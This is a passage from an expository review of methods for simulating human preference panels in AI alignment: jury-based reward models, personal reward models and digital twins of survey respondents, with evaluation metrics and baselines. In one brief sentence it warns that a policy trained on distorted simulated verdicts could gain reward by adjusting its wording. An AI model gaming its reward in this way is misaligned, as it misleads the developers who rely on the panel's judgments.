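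Freedman's pipeline uses this technique to address the further problem that values change. Freedman imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI had succeeded, aligned their system to the values of the day and put it to use as widely as people use language models now. We would find that system repressive, and its influence might have slowed the changes in values that made us think so. Repeating the alignment process every few years would prevent this but take too many resources, so Freedman tries to reduce the resources each update needs.

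The first two stages fit the personal reward models and have a jury of them vote on candidate responses. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change who wins, as it can under Borda count. In the third stage, after values have had time to shift, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits each participant's weights on the frozen basis rewards and adds their models to the pool of jurors.

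There is no preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the pipeline on the past, with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each simulated person has a weight for each of six moral concerns that psychologists measure by questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand. For example, three-quarters of the 16th-century group are traditionalists who give high weight to authority and purity and negative weight to equality. The pipeline then estimated each person's weights from their comparisons on six questions, such as whether the law should punish blasphemy.

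The estimated models ranked pairs of responses to three new questions the same way as the true models 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. In seven of nine cases, juries from a single century chose the same response under all four voting rules Freedman applied, but juries drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of three questions.

On whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, the mixed jury's most common winner under instant-runoff voting was a flat refusal on religious grounds. Under Borda count and Copeland's rule, it was a response in favor of extending the vote to women in orderly steps. Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 members each, and each of these responses won in only about two-thirds of them under a given rule, so the result also depended on which members were drawn. A panel with fixed members avoids redrawing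 the jury for every case, but its judgments still depend on the initial draw.

Freedman also derives a bound on how far the jury can drift from the population. Suppose the developer recruits N people per period and keeps everyone from the last ω periods, and that the population's values move by at most δ per period. Then the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most the sum of

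- the average error in the jurors' estimated weights,
- the error from having a finite sample of people, and
- (ω − 1)δ / 2, because some of the jurors are out of date.

With a five-period window, the last term is at most 2δ. A shorter window reduces this term but leaves fewer jurors, which increases the sampling error. When there are many basis rewards, the sampling error shrinks slowly as jurors are added. At the rate Freedman expects, halving the error with six basis rewards could take more than 32 times as many jurors.

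This is an easy test because the simulated annotators choose by the same kind of formula that the method fits to them, and the method is given the six moral concerns instead of having to discover them. Agreement of around 90% therefore measures how well the method estimates annotators' weights from a few comparisons when the annotators are known to have such weights.

The bound measures only differences that the frozen basis rewards can express. For example, members might be split in ten years over whether a chatbot may claim to have feelings. If no case in the original data touched on this, there might be no basis reward for it, and refitting the weights would not create one.

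### A test on real people's choices

Freedman has since joined a team that checked the first stage on real data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. For Ana and Ben, the shared part is (0, 0.5) and the deviations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). This split lets the team test how much accuracy drops on choices the model hasn't seen when they set every deviation to zero.

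They applied the method to two collections. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on value-laden prompts. The team also used Zhang and colleagues' five-country collection, Community Alignment, taking 200 people who had judged in English, with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model turned each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the method learned its basis rewards using those numbers as input.

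On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64% of the unseen choices, and the new method predicted 67%. All of that gain came from the shared part, since removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. Removing the penalty on deviations did not help, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On both collections, the method predicted a person's choices about as well with another person's weights as with their own.

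For 60 people left out of the original fit, the team froze everything else and learned a deviation from a few of their choices:

| Comparisons from the new person | Shared part only | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Treating the newcomer as an average member would have worked at least as well at every size. With five comparisons, the personal term mostly fits noise.

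If this carries over to panels, it undermines the reason for simulating members one by one. A hundred reward models that differ little from their shared part would rank most responses the same way, so their votes would look nearly unanimous however divided the real panel was. The choice of voting rule, which was so important in Freedman's simulations, would then make little difference.

A null result can also mean that the method doesn't work, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two tests to rule this out. In the first, they created 60 artificial users with known likes and dislikes, all judging the same pool of responses. One set of weights for everybody predicted 52% of unseen choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. In the second, they planted a preference in PRISM's real data by assigning people to two groups with opposite tastes and altering the numbers for each pair of responses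 to match. With about 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

So the method finds strong individual preferences when they exist. But the artificial users' preferences were easy to detect, and real differences in taste may be weaker or more complicated. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own true preferences rather than someone else's. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to what the method can recover from these data, and don't claim that people lack individual preferences.

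The same work casts doubt on earlier figures for LoRe. The software that Bose and colleagues released stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list. This added stray brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses, so a model could tell the two apart by punctuation alone. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting, accuracy on unseen choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected their published results.

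On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe did about 3 points worse than the existing reward model. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, so it had memorized its training data. LoRe's ban on negative weights also hurt it. With the artificial users and a single basis reward, LoRe was at chance while the new method reached 89%, and LoRe needed a second basis reward to catch up. The published accuracy figures for LoRe are no longer good evidence that it works on real people, though these results don't show that the low-rank idea is wrong.

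### Evidence that personal models can help

The best evidence on the other side comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who tested their method on live users. They learned users' weights and used them to steer OpenAI's GPT-4o, and users preferred the personalized response to the model's default 67% of the time. They also report that five answers were enough to beat an ordinary reward model when language models played the users. On PRISM, they report large gains.

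The result with real users deserves weight because people judged new responses written for them. But those responses were compared with GPT-4o's default, so some of the gain could come from qualities that nearly everybody likes, such as better structure. In that case, Ana would have been just as pleased with a response tuned to Ben. Having her compare a response tuned to her with one tuned to Ben would show whether this is so. The PRISM win rates have a different weakness because they rely on language models as judges. As Bose and colleagues observe, researchers can't go back to the people in an old dataset and ask what they think of newly generated responses.

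*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much knowing what a person wants can improve predictions of which response suits them. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that user wanted the answer to address. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the points and another that avoided them. Without information about the user, the best reward model picked the response that covered the points 75.94% of the time. When Gemini was given the list, it picked that response 98% to 99% of the time.

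The second figure is close to guaranteed because the same model wrote the responses to follow or violate the same list. The first is more interesting because it shows that general standards of quality alone get a model most of the way from chance to 76%. Pasting a user's past questions into the reward model's input made the model less accurate. Training a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely wishes restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

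This supports asking members for their reasons, as OpenAI did in its collection by having participants score criteria. It provides little evidence about learning from a record of verdicts, because the benchmark has only one question per user.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model made of several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given prompt. Ordinary training leaves the experts nearly identical, so reweighting them has little effect. The researchers added penalties that send each prompt to only a few experts and push the experts to disagree. Adapting the router to a new preference with 50 examples then raised accuracy by 25.81 points to 72.10%, compared with 9.57 points for the same design without the penalties.

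Those new preferences, however, were named qualities such as humor or scientific rigor, and each set of examples followed one quality consistently. Many of them ran against what the original model favored, so it started below 50% and had a lot of room to improve. Few panel members judge so consistently by one quality. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of individual (simulated) users, the gain was 2.47 points, while the versions without the penalties got slightly worse. For panels, then, the training of the basis rewards matters, and adapting to a person is much harder than adapting to a quality.

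### Why the results conflict

Jury learning found a large benefit from modeling individuals, and Eldagla and colleagues found none. One difference between them is the form of the judgment. Toxicity raters gave each comment a score on its own, while the people in PRISM and Community Alignment compared responses. Suppose that member i's score for response y has three parts:

score_i(y) = q(y) + s_i + t_i(y)

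Here q(y) is the part everybody agrees on, s_i is how lenient or severe the member is in general, and t_i(y) is the member's particular taste. When the member compares A with B, the difference is

q(A) − q(B) + t_i(A) − t_i(B)

and s_i has disappeared. A lenient member and a severe one with the same tastes choose the same response every time.

For instance, suppose q is 3 for response A and 2 for response B, and members accept any response that scores at least 2.5. A lenient member (s = 1) accepts both responses, an average member (s = 0) accepts only A, and a severe member (s = −1) rejects both. A pooled model that treats all three as average predicts four of the six verdicts correctly. A model that also learns s for each member predicts all six. But all three members prefer A to B, so learning s does not improve predictions of their comparisons.

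Some evidence supports this explanation. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity model became far more accurate for each rater after researchers shifted its scores up or down by a fixed amount per person. But none of these studies measures how much of jury learning's improvement came from severity, so severity's role in the conflict is an inference. Researchers could test it by converting each person's toxicity ratings into comparisons between comments and refitting the individual models. If most of the benefit of knowing the rater disappeared, severity would be the main reason for that benefit.

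The distinction matters for what a panel should record. If its members judge whether each response is acceptable, a simulator needs to know their severity to predict how many would accept it. But a simulator that has learned only severity predicts that strict members reject more of everything, so it can't distinguish a response that offends one religious bloc from one disliked by strict members scattered across the panel. Severity also doesn't help a policy choose between two responses, because a member's severity shifts both rewards equally.

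Shenfeld and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also used comparisons, so severity can't account for their favorable results. Their baselines and users probably explain more. In Eldagla and colleagues' test, a shared part fitted to the data beat the existing reward model by 3 points without any information about individuals. A study that compares personal models only with an off-the-shelf model could attribute that gain to personalization. Artificial users and named qualities also supply strong, consistent preferences, the condition under which the method succeeded for Eldagla and colleagues.

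Two findings count against lack of data as an explanation. Although PRISM has few comparisons per person, about 15 were enough to recover the planted preference, and people with 250 or more comparisons in Community Alignment showed no benefit either. More data might still reveal subtler tastes. The responses may also not have differed in ways that divide people, though this is less likely for Community Alignment because the team that collected it had studied that problem.

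A more serious possibility is that the 4,096 numbers leave out what people disagree about. They came from a reward model trained to give one score for everyone, and such training does little to preserve features that half of people like and half dislike. The planted preference doesn't rule this out, because the researchers inserted it directly into those numbers, after any such features would have been lost. Retraining more of the underlying model on choices labeled with who made them, which Bose and colleagues' framework allows, would be a fairer test.

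Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from people choosing differently on different days, which no model of a person can predict. Measuring this inconsistency would require asking the same people again.

For now, a developer with a panel shouldn't assume that 50 recorded verdicts per member are enough to simulate its members individually. The developer can check this with little extra work by holding back some of each member's verdicts and predicting them with the member's own weights, with the shared weights, and with the weights of another member chosen at random. If the member's own weights do no better than the other two, the simulated panel is one average member counted many times, and the developer should use the shared model and describe it as one.

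## Language models made to answer as a particular person

A personal reward model learns only from a member's verdicts, whereas a language model can use almost anything that fits in a prompt, such as the member's life story, survey answers or reasons for an earlier verdict. In a Stanford University study of 1,052 Americans, interviews and survey answers greatly improved predictions of individual answers, but they helped less with moral attitudes, which are probably the study's closest equivalent to a panel's verdicts.

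### Personas, twins and fine-tuned simulators

Take a panel member who is 50, white, male, conservative and a strong Republican. A persona has only those five facts to go on, so it can't treat him differently from any other member who fits the description. A digital twin also has his interview or a few hundred of his survey answers, which the developer puts in the prompt every time the twin judges a case. The underlying model stays the same. (Names vary. The "digital personas" in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) have each respondent's own earlier answers, which makes them twins.)

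Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on many people's recorded answers, so it learns how people with different backgrounds and histories answer particular questions. A fine-tuned simulator can work from five facts about a person or from a full record. Either way, unlike personas and ordinary twins, it has been trained on how other people in the study answered.

### Building a twin

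The best-known twins come from Stanford. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 US adults. In November 2026 the team released a new version of the study with a newer model and many more comparisons. The procedure would work for a panel with few changes.

The first step is to collect a record of each person. Every participant spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which had 99 scripted questions and added about 80 follow-ups. The script, taken from a sociology study called the American Voices Project, starts with the person's life story and moves on to family, work, health, money, politics, race and religion. Participants also answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. They played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments.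 Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the team could measure how often people give the same answer again (retest consistency).

Next, the developer has to remove overlap between the record and the test. The interview and the survey both ask whether the participant's mother worked for pay, so a twin could "predict" that answer by copying it. A language model and then human reviewers screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions, and the team dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions. With those questions left in, the interview twins would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%. When a twin's record included survey answers, the team also removed the answers to the questions it was being tested on.

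Screening out duplicate questions still leaves closely related ones. A twin predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could be given that person's answer about sex between young teenagers. The equivalent on a panel would be two cases with the same prompt and slightly different responses.

The third step is the prompt, which contains an instruction to answer exactly as this person would, followed by the record and up to four questions with their answer options. The model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, has to pick one option for each question. Longer reasoning made no difference to its accuracy. For a panel, the developer would replace the survey question with a case and the answer options with "acceptable" and "not acceptable", or with the two responses to compare.

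Finally, the developer can ask for a single verdict or for a probability on each option. Probabilities are better for a panel because adding up forced choices distorts the predicted split. When Park and colleagues asked for probabilities, twins with both an interview and survey answers had a squared error 28% lower than a forecast that gave everybody the sample's overall split. For personas the improvement was only 3%, so their probabilities provided little information about individuals. Both sets of probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that options given a 70% chance were correct about 70% of the time.

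Simulated answers are cheap once the record exists. At list prices, a twin with both kinds of material cost about 0.8 cents per answer, compared with about 12 cents for a participant in the second round. At the twin's rate, the ten million verdicts in the earlier example would cost about $78,000. They would probably cost more, because a prompt with two full responses is longer than a survey question.

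### How often the Stanford twins were right

On the 150 survey questions that remained, the team counted how often each simulator chose exactly the answer the person had given:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer, the same for everybody | 59.3% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
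| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personas based on a person's age, gender, race, party and ideology scored only about one point higher than a method that ignored the person altogether. Personas based on a short self-written paragraph did no better. Twins based on an interview and survey answers beat the personas by more than 12 points, which put them about two-thirds of the way to retest consistency.

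The fine-tuned figure needs more careful reading because the training data included hundreds of other people's answers to the test questions. The team trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on four-fifths of the participants at a time and tested it on the rest. Given the same records, the model scored 69.0% before training. Trained with only demographic facts, it scored 62.2%, so the personal record still mattered most. A conventional statistical classifier that also had other people's answers, but not the interviews, scored 72.6%. With only 25 other people's answers to a question, the classifier's score fell to 57.6%, below the score for always guessing the most common answer.

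A response that a policy has just written has no verdicts from anybody. For new cases, then, the better guide is the 72.8% from twins without fine-tuning, and even that is probably optimistic, because it averages over very different kinds of question. On facts and behaviors, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work, interview twins matched 80% of answers and personas 65%. On social and moral attitudes the gap was much smaller:

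| Source of the prediction | Social and moral attitudes matched |
|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 61% |
| Interview | 65% |
| The person's other survey answers | 68% |
| Interview and survey answers | 69% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79% |

The content of the interviews explains much of this. For 200 participants, the team had Claude check whether the transcript stated or implied the answer to each survey question. Claude found that it did for 70% of the questions about facts and behaviors, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. For example, someone who says they have been on disability for 17 years has more or less revealed that they have no supervisor. Few life stories reveal as clearly what a person thinks about a moral question, and even fewer reveal whether they think a chatbot should take a side on universal basic income.

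The models failed to predict individuals' choices in the economic games. In one game, each participant received $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the stranger would receive triple the amount and could return some of it. With every game on a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gives a typical error of 0.28. Personas had an error of 0.27 and twins with both kinds of material had 0.29, while participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but only by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

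The model seems to have relied on its own defaults. With no information about a person, it sent half the money in the trust game, whereas real participants sent 68%. Adding a person's full record hardly changed the model's average. Claude found some basis in the interviews for predicting a game choice in only 5.5% of cases. Judging a chatbot's response is more like stating an attitude than betting real money, so a panel's twins should predict verdicts better than game choices. But when a task is unlike anything in a person's record, as in the games, the twin still produces an answer, which may come mostly from the model's defaults.

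(Three members of the team, Park included, cofounded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behavior. They had designed the study and collected the data before founding it.)

### What the 85% measured

People often quote the 2024 version as showing that twins are 85% accurate. They weren't. The team had divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own retest consistency:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share the person repeats two weeks later

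The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, got an average of 68.85% of the answers right on all 177 questions. Dividing that by 81.25%, the average used for normalizing, gives 85%. The team later dropped 27 of the questions because they overlapped with the interview. Without those, the same twins matched 65.6% of answers, or 83% after normalizing.

Dividing a simulator's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers is reasonable, because it is unfair to expect a simulator to match every answer from someone who changes one in five within two weeks. But comparing the resulting percentage with zero is misleading. Giving everybody the most common answer scores 59.3 / 79.5, or about 75%, without using any information about individuals, so 83% is a modest achievement.

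A better scale would run from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to retest consistency, a distance of 20.2 points. The GPT-4o interview twins covered 31% of that distance, the interview twins built on Claude Opus 5.5 covered 50%, and those that also had survey answers covered 67%. Better models and better records have both helped a lot since 2024, but these gains tend to look small in the normalized figures (83%, 88% and 92%).

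### Eight distortions

Accurate individual answers can still add up to a strange population. The 2026 version therefore compares simulated and real participants on eight measures, each of which captures a known fault of simulated samples. The twins in this table have both an interview and survey answers:

| Measure | Personas | Twins | Real people | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
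| Error in a question's average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between simulated and real distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between answers to two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
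| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess of self-interested choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Richer records closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between personas and people. The second row measures under-dispersion, meaning that simulated answers vary less from person to person than real ones do. On a panel, this would make contested cases look settled. The rows on correlation are just as important, because they show that a simulated person's opinions are too easy to predict from one another. Real conservatives hold plenty of liberal opinions, and real liberals hold plenty of conservative ones, but the twins show less of this mix. A simulated panel with this fault would make scattered dissenters look like a bloc, and a rule that protects blocs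 would then protect a group that doesn't exist.

In the experiments, participants saw one of two versions of a story or task. The difference between the two groups was typically about five times as large among twins as among people. If the same happens with verdicts on AI responses, small changes in wording could swing a simulated panel far more than a real one, which would make it easier for a policy trained on the simulated verdicts to gain reward by adjusting its wording.

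Fine-tuning with full records closed a median of 69% of the gap. It also brought the typical size of the simulated experimental effects close to that of the real ones, though the model had trained on other participants' results from the same experiments, and it failed to reproduce one of the effects at all. Fine-tuning did not improve results on the games.

The team also ran the model with no personal information and compared its answers with those of the personas and the twins. Personas agreed with this generic model on 75% of questions, but with the people they were supposed to represent on only 61%. Twins agreed with the generic model on 64% and with the people they represented on 73%. A panel of personas would therefore mostly repeat the generic model's answers, while the twins' answers do carry information about individuals.

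The severity of each distortion also depends on the model. Answers from GPT-4o personas varied almost as much as those from real people, so under-dispersion was worse with the newer, more accurate model. Opus twins also gave the same answer about 95% of the time across two runs, far more consistently than people do. A developer who upgrades the model behind a simulated panel should expect to measure these distortions again.

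### How much, and in what form

Two other studies from 2026 varied how the twins were built but kept the people and questions the same. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984. Each person had answered 949 usable questions. They set aside 183 of the questions for testing and used the rest to build twins in 60 ways, combining three open models, five amounts of information, two formats for the record, and either answering directly or reasoning first.

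The best combination scored 78.8%, but this score isn't comparable with the Stanford figures because close answers earned partial credit. Answering 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale counted as 0.83. A model with no information about the person scored 65% to 66% by giving the answers most people would give. With the same model and format, demographic facts raised the score to 70.6%, and the full record raised it to 76.2%.

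More information about a person helped, but adding the first 182 answers to the demographic facts left average accuracy unchanged. The next two batches of 182 produced most of the gain, and the last batch added little. Accuracy improved most on questions where the model's generic answer was often wrong (8.6 points) and least where it was usually right (2.2 points). This is encouraging for panels, because a developer most needs personal information on cases where members depart from the obvious answer.

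Randomly selected questions worked as well as the questions on which people disagree most, which the researchers had expected to be the most useful to include. A panel organizer therefore probably doesn't need to fill the record with controversial cases, although the researchers didn't test choosing questions for their relevance to the one being predicted.

Kinzinger and Hartmann gave the models either a person's raw questions and answers or a written summary. With the full record, the raw answers gave better results every time, by up to 2.4 points for one model and up to 9.8 for another. One woman had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary said only that she does not react annoyed, which leaves out how strongly she answered. Having the models reason before answering left accuracy about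 the same, but two of the three models got better at ranking people on each question from most to least agreement. Reasoning also took between 3 and 21 times as long.

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite about summaries. The study used 100 people from Twin-2K-500, which contains about 500 answers from each of some 2,000 Americans. A language model turned each person's answers into a profile of their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. Two small OpenAI models then predicted the person's answers to questions about cognitive biases and about whether they would buy certain products at a given price. Predictions from the profile scored 1.27 points higher than predictions from the raw answers with one model, and 1.19 points higher with the other.

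Ye and colleagues then varied the profile to find out why. Removing the headings had no detectable effect, and neither did letting the profile-writing model speculate more freely about the person. Almost all the gain came from the part about values, and almost all of that was on the pricing questions, where adding this part raised accuracy by 3.40 and 2.60 points. It drew on the person's earlier answers about what they would pay for things, which probably explains the gain. Adding it also lowered accuracy on two questions about sunk costs, by 7.35 and 11.40 points. When they gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight instead of letting pricing count for a third of the score, most of the overall gains disappeared.

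So the studies conflict less than they appear to. A summary that blurs people's answers makes predictions worse, and a profile that highlights relevant preferences can make them slightly better. At Stanford, replacing the transcript with bullet points lowered the score by less than a point. An organizer should keep the raw record, since anybody can write a profile from it later, and worry more about whether the record contains anything relevant to the cases.

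### What to collect from each member

Panelists' verdicts on earlier cases are the most relevant data to collect for a panel on AI behavior. None of these studies had such verdicts, so the argument for collecting them rests on how well survey answers worked as predictors. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because the answers are similar in kind to what is being predicted. Their results fit this explanation, since a person's other survey answers predicted attitudes better than the interview did, but predicted facts about the person's life less well.

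The two versions of the study differed in which answers they withheld from the twins. In 2024 the team removed every answer in the same category as the question being predicted, and GPT-4o twins built on the remaining answers reached a normalized accuracy of 0.76. In 2026 they removed only the answer to that question, and twins built on the same model and mostly the same kind of answers reached 0.82. The comparison is rough, because the earlier test covered only 100 people and a slightly different set of questions, but it suggests that a good part of a survey record's value comes from the questions most similar to the one being predicted.

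The same is likely to be true of verdicts. Fifty verdicts on political prompts may help to predict another political verdict but do little to predict verdicts on medical advice. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its method, which specifies the survey answers that should affect a prediction and in which direction, transferred to new people and new products, but the evidence covers only pricing questions, not other subjects or formats. Members' cases should therefore cover the range that the policy will encounter in training. They should also include some judgments of single responses as well as comparisons, so that a twin can learn how strict each member is.

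Members should also explain some of their verdicts. A member's life history might show that she is devout, and her verdict might show that she rejected a response about leaving a religion, but neither shows whether she objected to the advice or to its tone. Knowing which could settle how she would judge many later cases. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested reasons separately.

Members should return after about two weeks to judge a few cases again, which measures their consistency, and to judge some new cases that are kept out of the record. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* offers a design for testing on later answers. It builds a twin of each of 6,276 members of a Dutch survey panel from answers given before 2023 and tests it on answers from 2023 onward. Matching answers given on the same day as the source material is easier. When Park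 and colleagues scored their twins against the second round of answers instead of the first, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for twins built from both the interview and the survey record, but only from 69.4% to 68.5% for those built from the interview alone. The larger drop may arise because a survey record partly reflects a person's mood or way of answering that day.

A life-history interview is harder to justify. It needn't take two hours, since deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. However, the remaining fifth still touched on many subjects, and a 24-minute interview might not. Privacy is the bigger problem. The Stanford script includes questions about arrests, debts, drinking and depression, and its participants agreed only to academic use of their data. Members of a developer's panel would have to let a company use such material to train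 a commercial product.

The interview is intrusive and might gain the developer very little. Adding it to a person's survey answers raised accuracy on social and moral attitudes from 68% to 69%. A member could judge 120 more cases in the two hours the interview takes, at a minute per case, and that looks like a better use of their time for most panels.

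## Testing a simulated panelist on new cases and new people

We can only tell whether a simulator works by testing it on verdicts kept out of the member's record, however rich that record is. The difficulty of the test depends on what is new in it. In the largest test of digital twins on new questions, the twins' answers were barely closer to the real people's answers than those of a model given no information about any individual.

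### Known or new member, familiar or new kind of case

Suppose Ana has judged 50 prompts about politics, and Dev joined the panel this morning with nothing on record but a short questionnaire.

| | Familiar kind of case | New kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Known member | How would Ana judge a 51st political prompt? | How would Ana judge medical advice to a teenager? |
| New member | How would Dev judge a political prompt, given how others judged similar ones? | How would Dev judge medical advice, when nobody on the panel has judged any? |

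Extending a panel's labels depends on the tests in the top row, because the members stay the same and the cases are new. If the organizer chose the panel's cases well, most cases at the start of training will resemble them. But the policy's responses change as it trains, so later cases increasingly fall in the right column. The most important test for a developer is therefore the one with a known member and a new kind of case. The bottom row matters when new members replace those who leave, or when the developer wants to predict the judgments of people outside the panel.

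Verdicts are also harder to predict when no one else has judged the case. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) cites a language model further trained on General Social Survey answers, which predicted people's missing answers well but did less well on questions the survey had never included. Predicting verdicts deleted at random from a table of members and cases is therefore an easier test than predicting verdicts on a policy's new responses, which no one has judged yet.

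### Five measures of fidelity

Write v_i for member i's verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject), q_i for the simulator's predicted probability that the member accepts, and p for the share of the panel that accepts. The average of the q_i is q̄. The usual measures are:

- **Raw accuracy** = share of verdicts that match the prediction, after rounding q_i to a yes or no. On rating scales, researchers often give partial credit: 1 − |rating − prediction| / range.
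- **Normalized accuracy** = raw accuracy / retest consistency.
- **Correlation across people on one case** = Σ(v_i − p)(q_i − q̄) / √[Σ(v_i − p)² × Σ(q_i − q̄)²], summed over the members who judged that case.
- **Brier score** = average of (q_i − v_i)². Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for everybody always scores 0.25.
- **Panel-level error** = |q̄ − p|, the gap between the predicted and real shares.

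Raw accuracy is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose 90 of 100 members accept a response. A simulator that predicts acceptance for everyone is right 90% of the time but finds none of the dissenters. Another simulator flags ten members as dissenters, five of them correctly. It makes ten errors, because it wrongly flags five members who accept and misses five dissenters, so it is also right 90% of the time.

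| Simulator | Accuracy | Dissenters found | Correlation | Brier score | Panel-level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that everyone accepts | 90% | 0 of 10 | undefined | 0.100 | 10 points |
| Gives everyone a 90% chance of accepting | 90% | 0 of 10 | undefined | 0.090 | 0 |
| Flags ten members, five correctly | 90% | 5 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.072 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the developer has converted the flags into calibrated probabilities, 50% for flagged members and 94% for the rest. Only the last simulator has any information about individuals, but the accuracy scores don't reflect this. Normalizing the scores doesn't help, since it divides all three by the same number.

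The Brier score does separate them, although the differences look small. Forecasting 90% for everyone scores 0.090, and flagging lowers that by a fifth, to 0.072. When forecasts are well calibrated, the proportional improvement on a single case equals the square of the correlation, and 0.44 squared is about 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 therefore reduces the error by only 4%, even if a study reports it as statistically significant.

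Correlations can also mislead, because researchers can calculate them either across cases for one member or across members on one case. Across many cases, almost any simulator's ratings correlate well with almost any member's, since nearly every member would rate patient homework help above a string of insults. Across members on one case, these shared preferences drop out, and the correlation depends only on the differences between people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation between real people and their twins. Over 17 tasks, the twins' average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, depending on the language model. Correlations within a person were medium to large. Correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

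### Baselines a simulator has to beat

A score means little until a cheaper method has tried the same test. For a simulated panel, the developer should run at least these:

- the commonest verdict on each case, predicted for everybody
- the same language model with no information about the member
- a persona with only the member's demographics
- another member's twin, scored against this member's verdicts

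The developer doesn't yet know the most common verdict on a new response, so a simulator that only ties with this baseline could still be a good guide to the majority, though it can't tell members apart. The fair comparison on a new case is with the language model without personal information, which any developer can run.

The most direct check that a twin represents a particular person is to test how well another member's twin predicts that person's verdicts. If Ben's twin predicts Ana's verdicts as well as her own twin does, her record has added nothing. Eldagla and colleagues ran this check on personal reward models and found that swapping weights between people made almost no difference. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that tests of averages can't replace this check, because shuffling the twins' answers among the people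 would break every link between a person and their own twin without changing the average or the spread.

The same study found something close to this when it measured, across 12 classic experiments, how well each twin predicted whether its person would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version. In an experiment on whether describing a choice as a gain or a loss changes people's preferences, the effect was similar among people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94), but the correlation between people and their own twins was only 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

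Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested forecasts of individual answers using a score similar to Brier's that allows for rating scales. They gave 14 "decision models", language models that return a probability for each answer option instead of text, 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, position and sector. The baseline gave everyone the answer frequencies of 163 other employees. All 14 models did worse than this baseline, by between 6% and 55%. Most of the loss came from wrong averages, so a failure to personalize can't account for all of it. Even a statistical model fitted to real answers, using the same 11 facts, improved on the baseline by only 1.0%. The profiles contained too little information for any simulator to do well, which is a reason to check how well a person's record can predict their answers before attributing poor forecasts to the model.

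### The Columbia mega-study

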